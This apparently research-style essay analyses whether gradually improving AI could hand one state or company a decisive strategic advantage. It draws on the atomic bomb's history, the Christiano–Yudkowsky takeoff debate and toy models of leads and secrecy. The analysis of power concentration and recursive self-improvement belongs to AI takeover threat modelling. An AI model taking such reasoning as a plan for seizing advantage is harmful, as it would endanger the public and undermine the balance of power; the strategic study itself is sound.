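Ord draws the bomb's prerequisites as a map of steps joined by "and" and "or". The bomb required the basic ideas, major political commitment and development of the weapon. It could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A uranium bomb required natural uranium, any one of several methods for separating its isotopes, and a fairly simple gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. A plutonium bomb required a reactor, a chemical process to extract the plutonium, and implosion, a very difficult technique for squeezing the plutonium with shaped explosives.

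Every programme made mistakes somewhere on the map. The main ones that Ord describes were often about steps that were not very hard.

| Step | Who went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb | United States, apparently Germany | The British corrected the Americans in 1941 |
| Using graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor | Britain, Germany | The Americans corrected the British; the Germans never found out |
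| Spacing lumps of uranium evenly through the reactor | Soviet Union, Germany | Soviet scientists changed course in 1943, with help from spies; the Germans in February 1945 |
| Separating isotopes with centrifuges | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | All three gave up during the war; small teams succeeded afterwards |

Steady work could end in a jump because no nuclear explosion was possible until the last necessary part was ready. From 1939 to 1945, scientists measured neutrons, built reactors and enriched uranium, and the programme advanced on many measures. On 16 July 1945 the Americans tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. The bomb fits the pattern from the wiki page on lumpiness, in which most insights make little difference until the last missing one is in place. But it depended on some large discoveries, such as fission, and on factories as well as insights.

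Ord calls these two kinds of work "insight" and "grind". The grind required a vast programme, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak and took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. About two thirds of the money went on construction. Ord attributes some 60% of the budget to isotope separation, but his breakdown gives that figure for the whole Oak Ridge site, where the three separation plants accounted for 51%. All the scientific work came to only 8%. Even so, the project's total cost equalled nine days of American war spending.

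The United States built the bomb first, although it had not led in the physics. British scientists were ahead on theory in 1941, and a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed in April 1942, three months before an American one did. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. The Americans also had money, exceptional managers and many refugee scientists, and they could pursue every promising method at once. This counts against premise 3, at least for inventions that need a lot of laborious work, because an actor with slightly worse ideas but far more factories may finish before the one with the best ideas.

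### Two nuclear analogies

Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often conflate two comparisons. One is with the bomb's potency relative to TNT. The other is with a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium that does very little as people add to it but becomes extremely reactive once it passes the critical mass. Yudkowsky has used the pile as an analogy for an AI that improves itself. In this analogy, making an AI more intelligent has little effect until it reaches a critical level, after which each improvement leads to others faster than its builders can react.

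Only the comparison with TNT bears on premise 2, because the pile stands for a sudden leap in AI itself, which premise 1 rules out. Someone who thinks the pile is a bad analogy for AI can still believe that gradually improving AI will help people discover something as powerful as the bomb.

Grace adds that the behaviour of a pile explains very little of the jump in potency. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after fission was discovered, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, explosives would have improved each year by about as much as they had previously improved in a thousand years.

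The jump in explosive power was large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, but the need for a critical mass reduced the warning rivals had. Without it, they might have seen small nuclear explosions in 1941 or 1942 and hurried to catch up.

### Why the cost did not jump

The plutonium bomb was no cheaper than TNT per unit of explosive energy, though AI Impacts calls the evidence weak, and the uranium bomb was much more expensive. Ord calculates an operating cost of $97 million per bomb, or about $7,500 per ton of TNT equivalent in the money of the time. TNT had cost roughly $900 a ton around 1920. The MAUD committee's forecast, which helped win support for the project, was $1.4 million per bomb, or about $390 per ton, which would have made atomic explosives cheaper than TNT.

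One theory would explain why costs rarely jump. Suppose every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, and people start each one as soon as it is worth doing. Nobody would then find a project that had suddenly become a great bargain, because someone would have done it earlier, when it was merely a good bargain. A new technology could still perform far better than the old one, but only at a high price.

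*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) found that governments in the early 1930s did not reject an atomic bomb as too expensive. Physicists generally thought it was impossible, and once governments took it seriously, they judged it worth a noticeable share of GDP.

In a post the following month, Grace also guessed that the bomb could have been much cheaper, but that the United States kept paying to get it sooner. If so, the war partly explains why the cost did not jump, and a leader in less of a hurry might have built the same weapon cheaply.

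Cost per ton of explosive also leaves out the cost of delivery. Grace notes that aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they dropped, and an atomic raid needed one bomber instead of a fleet. So the cost of destroying a city may have fallen sharply even though the cost per ton of explosive did not.

### Would an invention made with AI have the same features?

New physics, a threshold, late understanding and huge investment made the jump possible. Most of the advances people now expect from military AI don't depend on new physics. The key technologies in pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* are satellite surveillance, missile defence in space and better guidance. All rely on known principles but are currently too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear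 Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

If AI made weapons cheaper without improving their performance, that would be almost the opposite of the atomic bomb, which was suddenly far more powerful but had no sudden change in cost per ton of explosive power. A tenfold fall in costs over ten years would be about 21% a year, which would give rivals time to notice. AI might also reveal an unknown physical effect, like the high-temperature superconductivity discovered in ceramics in 1986, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

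A threshold is more likely to recur, because it need not come from physics. If a method of breaking a cipher steadily improved from taking a thousand years to read a message to taking an hour, it would go from useless to extremely valuable. To the people relying on the cipher, this would look like a sudden loss.

Rivals may not know how close such a threshold is, and the nuclear threshold was also hard to judge. From April 1939, physicists in every major power could read that a chain reaction was probably possible, but estimates of the material needed still ranged from tons to about a pound. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* nevertheless lists it as a limit of the nuclear analogy that great powers may misjudge one another's progress in AI.

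AI could make a sudden advantage from a late discovery either more or less likely. The first bomb came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and AI that speeds up research could make such gaps shorter. But a world with far more research should overlook fewer facts like fission for years at a time, and so have fewer large surprises left to discover.

The centrifuge was the most obvious way to separate uranium isotopes, but wartime engineers committed too early to poor designs. After the war, small teams made it work with fairly minor changes and existing engineering, and Ord reports that it became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. An actor with slightly better AI might well gain an advantage in this way, without new physics and perhaps without a vast factory, by finding a cheap method that everyone else had tried and abandoned.

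The Manhattan Project's huge investment is the feature that would be hardest for AI to replace. If AI had done all the project's science for free, the budget would have fallen by 8%. Ord warns that spending understates the value of insight, because no country could quickly get more first-rate scientists at any price. AI could have eased that shortage, which may have been Germany's main handicap, but someone would still have had to build Oak Ridge. A company with a small lead in AI would therefore struggle to make this kind of invention alone, unless the invention is mostly software or needs only small amounts of material.

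### How representative the bomb is

The case for giving the bomb a lot of weight is that past trends in explosives were a poor guide to it. Someone extending those trends in 1935 would have predicted slightly better TNT, while someone comparing the energy in nuclei with the energy in chemical bonds would have known that a nuclear explosive, if one were possible, would be enormously stronger. On this view, we can learn little from the record of ordinary inventions about one that works on different principles, and should study its mechanism instead.

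*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Rick Korzekwa, 2022) gives the best evidence on the other side. The first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use. The first laser, for example, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception he knows and attributes it to the constraints on the Manhattan Project. The project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and secretly from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Without those constraints, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. Korzekwa presents his patterns as impressions and puts the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at about 50%.

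Grace observes that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history, apparently by coincidence. In peacetime, governments might have spent less and taken longer, and more countries might have reached the bomb at about the same time. Ord considers the bomb one of the most informative cases available, but he warns against fitting expectations too closely to it and recommends also studying less dramatic cases, such as semiconductors.

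The two sides are partly answering different questions. The bomb proves that a jump of this size can happen, even if many other inventions had disappointing first versions. But it is almost no evidence of how often such jumps happen, for which AI Impacts' wider collection is a better guide. Korzekwa's explanation also gives a reason for concern about a race between states. He expects most new AI capabilities to appear first in poor systems, but thinks a multi-billion-dollar state effort could produce a first version of very large strategic value. Governments that believe they are in a race are the most likely to pay for such an effort.

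## Whether small gains in AI capability can bring a large invention within reach

The United States built the atomic bomb first because it had more money and factories, not because its physicists were ahead. Under Premise 3, a decisive invention would instead go to the actor with the most capable AI. If that actor's AI is only slightly better than a rival's, a slight difference in capability must sometimes determine who has an invention and who does not. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how often this happens in technology.

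### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

Christiano argued in 2018 that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to figure out. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will build it before anyone builds the better one. He concluded that very powerful AI should arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI has already transformed. He applied the same argument to military power. If one project's AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a competitor could have built a weaker AI somewhat earlier for less money, gained a fairly large military advantage, and used it to take the first project's resources.

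Christiano thinks this argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the case for it were nearly as strong as the case for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons. But his argument is about AI itself, so someone could accept everything he says about AI and still expect gradually improving AI to produce another invention that, like nuclear weapons, brings a sudden jump.

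Christiano's argument also depends on competition. He says AlphaGo beat earlier Go programs by a wide margin because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects far fewer such surprises once AI attracts trillions of dollars, because people will find each improvement as soon as it is worth having.

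Christiano gives a similar answer to Yudkowsky's favourite example, the evolution of humans. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so large improvements in that ability may have been easy but unused. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it hires one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to leave such large improvements unused.

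The crowding of AI research is a good reason to expect gradual progress in AI, but it also implies that jumps are likely in fields where few people have been trying. Spending trillions of dollars on AI does not make every branch of weapons research equally crowded. A state that could hire millions of AIs capable of good research could enter a neglected field much as Google DeepMind entered Go.

### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

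Yudkowsky accepts that an earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 important ideas in a later one, but he thinks the earlier system may still have much less effect. One of his examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was clearly a forerunner of the second, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's shape.

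*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone publishes a paper about it in a third-tier journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though its rate of improvement is the same in both years.

The commenter Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, roughly continued the existing trend in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that the trend had not shown what such a model would be able to do. No one can tell in advance from perplexity scores alone that a model with one score will be useful while a model with a slightly worse score will not. Forecasters can therefore extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a given score, but not when an AI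 will first be able to invent a superweapon.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in the number of jobs AI does, what people pay for it and its results on any existing benchmark. If Yudkowsky thought these measures missed what mattered, he could propose another. Christiano would remain sceptical if he could not. Barnett also found it suspicious that the things that supposedly jump are so hard to measure.

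Gwern is right that a smooth trend does not show at what point a new ability will appear, but Christiano is also right that a prediction of unspecified jumps is too vague to test. Christiano's answer works best for measures that add up many abilities. Suppose AI learns to do a thousand equally valuable jobs, each of them suddenly but all at different times. Its total value then rises in steps of 0.1% of the final total, which looks smooth.

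The answer works less well for a measure that depends on one best invention. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that Christiano might expect the destructiveness of the worst superweapon invented by AI to grow gradually. But the equivalent measure for weapons invented by people jumped in 1945 with the atomic bomb, as Christiano accepts. For premise 3, then, this is the kind of measure he asked for, and he has little reason to be confident that it would grow gradually.

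Benchmarks cannot settle the matter for either side. Most report the share of a mixed set of tasks that a model completes. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* explains that such scores can roughly rank models but are unreliable evidence that progress has slowed or that a new model is a major leap. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on a bet about when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that tests AI capability, so it is more relevant to premise 1 than to what AI will invent.

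### A leader one month ahead

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how a small lead could matter. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and the leader is one month ahead of its rival. Suppose also that an invention has a capability threshold, a level of AI capability below which nobody can make it and above which anybody can.

When the leader crosses the threshold, its rival is a month behind, so the rival has 2^(−1/6), or 89%, of the leader's capability but does not have the invention. The rival crosses the threshold a month later.

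More generally, if capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the rival has 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the leader's capability and reaches the invention *L* months later. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best closed and open models. With a four-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the rival would have 63% of the leader's capability, and the leader would be the only one with the invention for four months.

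Gradual progress thus allows one actor to be the only one with an invention, but for no longer than its clock-time lead, meaning the time its rival needs to reach the point where that actor is now. This limit doesn't depend on how powerful the invention is. A leader one month ahead has one month alone with the invention, whether it is a slightly better battery or a weapon a thousand times stronger than any before it.

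The model assumes that the leader uses its new ability at once, which may not happen. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that reasoning models can do many tasks only if they have enough computing power to think them through. This makes it harder to know what a model is capable of. The leader will lose its one-month lead if it takes five weeks to give its AI the right problem and enough time to solve it.

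For the same reason, a rival might compensate for a weaker model by spending more on the problem. If capability on a task were proportional to computing power, a rival with 89% of the leader's capability could reach the threshold at the same time by using 12% more computing power. If capability rose only with the square root of computing power, the rival would need 26% more. A large company or state that cared enough about the invention could afford either increase, though it would have to know which invention to pursue. Some thresholds may also depend on an insight that the weaker model would not produce however much was spent on it.

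### When discovery is partly luck

Laboratories do not get research results as soon as they become capable of them. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI agents on computational research, describes research as "inherently random", so it averages results over many environments.

Suppose a leader and a rival are both already capable of making an invention, and each one's chance of finding it in any given week is proportional to its research effort. If their efforts are in the ratio 60 to 40, the rival will find the invention first 40% of the time, and premise 3 fails in those cases. If their efforts were proportional to the capabilities in the previous example, 100 to 89, the rival would be first 47% of the time. Even with a tenth of the leader's effort, the rival would be first 9% of the time.

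The leader's prospects get worse if there are many inventions or many rivals. If the leader makes 60% of the research effort and a single rival makes 40%, the leader has an 8% chance of being first to find all of five independent inventions. If the leader does 30% of the world's research and ten rivals do 7% each, the leader is far more likely than any one rival to be first, but there is a 70% chance that one of the rivals will be. Pruet and colleagues quote Neil Thompson, who expects that AI could make innovations appear in places that have not produced them before, and that this could upset the balance of power if it happened quickly.

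Luck also changes how long the winner has the invention to itself. Suppose the two actors' efforts are split 60 to 40, and it takes ten months on average for one of them to succeed. If the leader succeeds first, the rival still needs 25 months on average, as it did at the start, because its unsuccessful search has brought it no closer. If the rival succeeds first, the leader needs about 17 more months. Compared with the threshold model, luck makes the leader less likely to get the invention first but gives the winner much longer alone with it. This assumes that the loser learns nothing from the winner's success and makes no cumulative progress, so the real gap would probably be shorter.

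The two models can also be combined. Suppose the leader crosses the threshold a month before its rival, and both must then search for the invention, with the leader making 60% of the total effort and the rival 40%. If the leader's search would take a year on average, the one-month head start reduces the rival's chance of finding the invention first only from 40% to 37%. If it would take a week on average, the rival's chance falls below 1%. A short lead in AI is therefore most valuable for inventions that a capable enough AI can find almost immediately.

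The evidence is mixed on how much chance will determine who makes a discovery first in AI research. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. If this continues, they say, the group that first reaches one threshold will be first to reach many. But in *Scientist World*, the ranking of models depended on the kind of research. Fable 5 was best at improving existing methods, while Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 took the top two places at designing new methods from scratch, followed by an open model, GLM 5.2. The actor with the best AI could therefore face many competitors with a fair chance of making a discovery first, at least in computational research.

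Another finding suggests that competitors may succeed at about the same time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites evidence that leading models from four providers tend to make the same errors in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8 between pairs of models. This is probably because the developers train them on much the same data. Models that fail on the same problems may also succeed on the same ones. If so, a rival would usually make a discovery soon after the leader, as in the threshold model, and luck would rarely give one developer sole possession of an invention for long.

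### Gentle, abrupt and spiky improvement

Pruet and colleagues describe three ways in which AI might improve as developers put more resources into it. In the gentle case, capabilities rise gradually. In the abrupt case, they rise suddenly, so that a small lead in reaching superintelligence or another threshold could be decisive. The intermediate case is "spiky AI", which has extraordinary capabilities in narrow areas. Their example is the rapid improvement of AI models in cybersecurity. The cases also differ in how tempted a lagging country would be to attack before it is too late.

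The abrupt case contradicts premise 1, while the threshold model describes the gentle case. Spiky AI is harder to classify, because an AI can have a spike while its average capability rises gradually. If a model's success rate on one of twenty skills went from 10% to 90% while the others stayed the same, its average would rise by only four percentage points. That would look like ordinary progress to anyone who watched only the average, but if the skill were finding flaws in other countries' computer systems, the model's owner would have a large lead.

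Pruet and colleagues use military planning to show how more computing power could bring a sudden advantage. They define a system's planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably evaluate consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until one thinks far enough ahead. A classic example they give is reorganising supply lines. If a trap becomes visible only at the eighth decision, a planner that can look eight decisions ahead can set it for an opponent that can look only seven. A small increase in computing power can therefore make a whole class of operations possible.

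A small gain in AI capability can in principle bring a large invention within reach, but a small lead would not often produce this advantage. Suppose a planner has to examine ten plausible options at every decision. Looking one decision further ahead then takes ten times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every six months, that increase takes about 20 months, so a leader one month ahead can look further than its rival for only one month in every 20. Good planners ignore most options, so they need less extra computing power to look one decision further, and the leader has the advantage more often. With only two options worth examining at each decision, the leader would look further for one month in every six.

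Seeing one decision further also doesn't win a war by itself. The opponent has to walk into the trap, and the trap has to matter. Pruet and colleagues argue that a side that believes its opponent is short-sighted will find it worthwhile to set many traps, as long as it gains a lot when one works and loses only moderately when the opponent declines. Such a side might win a series of engagements, which is more like an ordinary military advantage than sole possession of an atomic bomb.

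### Inventions that need more than computation

In both the threshold model and the lottery, AI can do research by itself. That is nearly true for some inventions, but for others AI would do only a small part of the work. Pruet and colleagues list four examples of advances that could upset deterrence or stability, and these differ greatly in what they would require.

| Possible advance | Work needed to find it | Work needed to use it |
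|---|---|---|
| Breaking a widely used form of encryption | Mathematics and computation | Running the method on intercepted messages |
| Coatings that absorb radar or infrared | Making and measuring samples | Producing the coating and applying it to aircraft or ships |
| New sensors for detecting submarines | Building sensors and testing them at sea | Deploying many of them over large areas |
| Denser batteries for unmanned vehicles | Building cells and charging them repeatedly | Building battery factories and vehicles |

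Code-breaking fits the threshold model best, and AI has already made important discoveries in mathematics and cryptography in 2026. An AI can check an attempted solution within seconds and try again. This matters because, according to Pruet and colleagues, the history of deep learning suggests that it will solve any challenge with a measurable outcome given enough computing power and data. Computers can generate the data for encryption, but somebody has to make a sample of a new coating before it can be measured.

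Suppose a weapon takes one year to design and four years to test and build. An AI that made the design work a hundred times faster would shorten the project from five years to slightly over four. A rival whose AI took a month longer to design it, but whose factories were 10% faster, would finish about four months earlier. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for physical inventions than for software.

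The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such limits apply very broadly. In their view, AI is a "normal technology" that will change the world over decades. *Lab vs. Life* describes their four stages: people invent a method, turn it into products, start using the products, and change their organisations, laws and habits to suit. The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that the time for learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. How fast people adopt AI therefore limits how fast it can improve.

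Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to play board games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new scientific knowledge to come slowly too, since it often requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials. They think society will not and should not let AI developers expand these experiments rapidly.

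In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo, replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The forecasters argue that self-driving cars probably took two decades because their software learned too little from each hour of driving. Future AI may learn far more from the same data, and they see nothing to suggest that human learners are at the limit. They also deny that their prediction of very rapid progress involves any discontinuity, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

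This reply is convincing about the number of experiments but less so about how long each one takes. An AI that learns ten times as much from each test may need only a tenth as many tests. But if engineers have to know whether a battery survives two years of use, the AI can shorten the wait only by finding a quicker test that predicts the same result, which may be possible for some materials and not for others. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though it does not consider these barriers insurmountable.

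Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is weaker here than their argument about experiments. Premise 3 requires only one government or company to use its AI for one project, not a whole economy to change its habits. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace and that the users who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A government that feared losing a war might also accept risks that regulators would never allow a car company to take. Still, armed forces can be slow to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

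### How much AI speeds up science

For an invention that needs both computation and experiments, the value of a lead in AI depends on how much AI speeds up the research as a whole. Expert opinion on this varies widely. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down, because researchers might keep a flawed theory for longer if AI could make good predictions from it. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the case for acceleration was growing stronger every day, but that there were still "very few measurements" of AI's impact on science.

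Several studies published since then have measured parts of it. In the largest experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned about 31,000 new scientific manuscripts to receive either comments from a language model or nothing. Authors who got the comments posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month. Since few authors revise a paper in any given month, this came to only 0.005 extra revisions per paper. The comments date from 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence about what current models can do, and revising a manuscript is a much smaller step than inventing something new.

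The benefit was clear among early-career researchers, less-cited researchers, and those outside English-speaking countries. Among more established authors it was too small to distinguish from zero. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* likewise reports that experiments on writing and coding found the largest gains among less skilled workers. If AI helps weaker researchers most, it should narrow the gap between leading and lagging countries that use equally good AI. But these experiments tested AI as an assistant, and the pattern may not hold once AI does most of the research itself.

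Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* counts at least five measures of research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) measures the novelty of papers and their citations. It finds that researchers who apply existing AI tools to their field produce novelty mostly by combining ideas from different fields, while those who adapt AI to the field's own problems write highly novel, highly cited papers. Neither novelty nor citations show how much sooner a working device would exist.

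AI may also change which inventions people look for. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* warns that AI could draw attention towards questions that computers can handle and away from important ones with little data. A leader in AI would then tend to find new algorithms before new materials, and its rivals would be working on the same kinds of questions.

The most useful experiment would randomly assign different stages of research to people or to AI. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) calls for such trials, after comparing human and AI theories of racial and gender inequality. Trials in physics or engineering could show which stages are still limited by the speed of people and laboratories, and therefore how much of a one-month lead in AI would remain by the time there is a working invention.

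## Whether a leader's head start grows or shrinks as research speeds up

A developer whose AI is one month ahead gets one month alone with any invention that needs only a capable enough AI, assuming the lead stays at one month. If AI makes research much faster, the lead may grow or shrink, and each month of it may be worth more than it is today. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that faster research would both lengthen the lead and make each month of it more valuable, but he later found that half of the argument rested on a mistake.

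### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Christiano remarked that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this gradual picture and asked how far ahead a country would have had to be in the original industrial era to conquer everyone else. His answer was about 30 years.

He borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. Most of his examples are weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of fighter planes could shoot down aircraft 30 years older until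 it ran out of ammunition. No state conquered the world in this period because several were always close to the lead and kept one another in check.

Kokotajlo then calculated how long those 30 years of progress would take if technology advanced faster. At ten times the pace, they would take three years, and at 100 times, slightly under four months. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, so an AI project might well have one. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a gradual takeoff would give a single AI project a decisive strategic advantage.

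One reader objected that an army sent back in time would leave its suppliers behind. Germany in 1939 lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to finish conquering western Europe, and the Europe of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality to keep German tanks moving. Tsarist Russia could not have supplied what the Soviet Union did, either. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its economy within a year or two and then conquered the world, but the reader still expected the tanks to run out of fuel.

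An AI leader would have the same problem. A company far ahead in software would still buy its chips, electricity and machinery from an economy no more advanced than its rivals'. Another reader pointed out that the right comparison is sending one company back 30 years, not a whole country. A third recalled that better designs gave little lasting advantage in the battleship era, because every state with enough shipyards switched to the new type and the race began again. Thirty years is therefore probably too short a lead if it consists only of designs. The conversion is better supported, because a given amount of progress takes less time when progress is faster.

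### How one project could stay ahead of many

The rest of the world makes more discoveries than any one project, but Kokotajlo's toy model shows how a project could still get months or years ahead. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and all published discoveries. A project needs only a larger hoard than any other single project to be ahead.

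Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year, the other nine make 10 each, and every project publishes half of its discoveries. The public pool then grows by 51 a year. Including its own unpublished ones, the leader can use 57 new discoveries a year and each rival can use 56. The leader's advantage over each rival therefore grows by one discovery a year, even though the rivals together make 90 of the 102.

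Hoarding works only if the secrets don't leak. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions would still be human. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but he thinks secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the transition. In his scenario, the front-runner's lead falls from a year to six months midway, when he thought six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But six months at 10 to 100 times the pace is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought necessary.

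Christiano objected that companies let others use their technology because the revenue pays for more research. A project that refused would have less money than its competitors, and in a very fast-growing economy its backers would soon be much poorer than people who had sold their technology. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies already fund AI laboratories through years of losses, and that a government could pay for a secret project through taxes. Another commenter answered that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers now do this when they charge for access to a model but keep its weights (the numbers that define it) private. Keeping a technology secret therefore costs a leader less revenue than Christiano's objection implies.

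### Two ways to measure a lead

The mistake that Kokotajlo describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* was to confuse two measures of a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and a rival lacks, while a clock-time lead is the time the rival needs to catch up. If the rival's pace is steady,

clock-time lead = idea lead ÷ ideas the rival gains per year.

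If a rival gains 100 ideas a year, a 100-idea lead is worth one year, but it shrinks to about five weeks if the rival's pace rises tenfold. To keep a one-year lead at that pace, the leader would have to be 1,000 ideas ahead. The 2019 argument depended on a lead of up to three years lasting while everyone's research accelerated. Kokotajlo now thinks that, for a project producing only a small fraction of general progress, keeping such a lead would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

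Whether the idea lead can grow that much depends on how much the projects hoard. Suppose first that every project hoards all its ideas and makes progress in proportion to the ideas it already has. The leader has 200 ideas, the rival has 100, and both totals double every year, so the rival is one year behind. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The idea lead has grown from 100 to 800, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows.

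Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas are public. Each year both projects receive 90 public ideas, while the leader finds 10 of its own and the rival finds 9. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead, which is about a year of the rival's progress. If all these rates then rise tenfold, the leader gains 1,000 ideas over the next year and the rival gains 990, so the lead grows to 110 ideas. But the rival now gains 110 ideas in about 40 days, so the lead has shrunk from about a year to about 40 days. In Kokotajlo's analogy, a strong wind now pushes both cars and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration.

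When a general speed-up comes from something all projects share, it shrinks the leader's lead in clock time, but when each project speeds itself up with its own discoveries, that lead doesn't change. Kokotajlo told a commenter that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, at least when many projects contribute to progress.

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the idea lead instead, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". The idea lead probably matters more for an invention that works as soon as it is found, such as a method of breaking codes. A five-week lead is nearly useless for an invention that takes years to build, such as a new aircraft, however many ideas ahead the leader is.

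### What survives the correction

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and this point does not depend on the mistaken step. He added that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if economic and technological progress accelerated. A large state can do much of the relevant research itself, so less of its progress comes from advances that its rivals also share.

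Kokotajlo also guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. His toy model allows a rough test of this guess. Suppose a company and its ten rivals start level, and the world produces 1,000 relevant ideas a year. The company finds 300 of them and hoards them, while each rival finds 70.

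| What the ten rivals do | Ideas each rival gains in a year | Leader's position after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, so the leader can use it too | 700 | 300 ideas ahead, worth about five months |
| Hoard everything | 70 | 230 ideas ahead, worth over three years |
| Share with one another but not with the leader | 700 | 400 ideas behind |

The guess therefore depends less on the 30% than on whether the rivals can pool their work and keep it from the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they could, because he thought AI progress came mainly from rare, talented people talking face to face, and that a large coalition would leak more to the leader than the leader would leak to it. Christiano gave more weight to computing power, energy and data, which companies can buy and sell. The model also assumes that every discovery is different. Laboratories working on the same problems are likely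 to make many of the same discoveries, which would make all the gaps smaller.

### When AI research improves the researcher

The case where ideas produce more ideas is a simple form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this process could widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. How much the gap widens depends on how capability feeds back into research.

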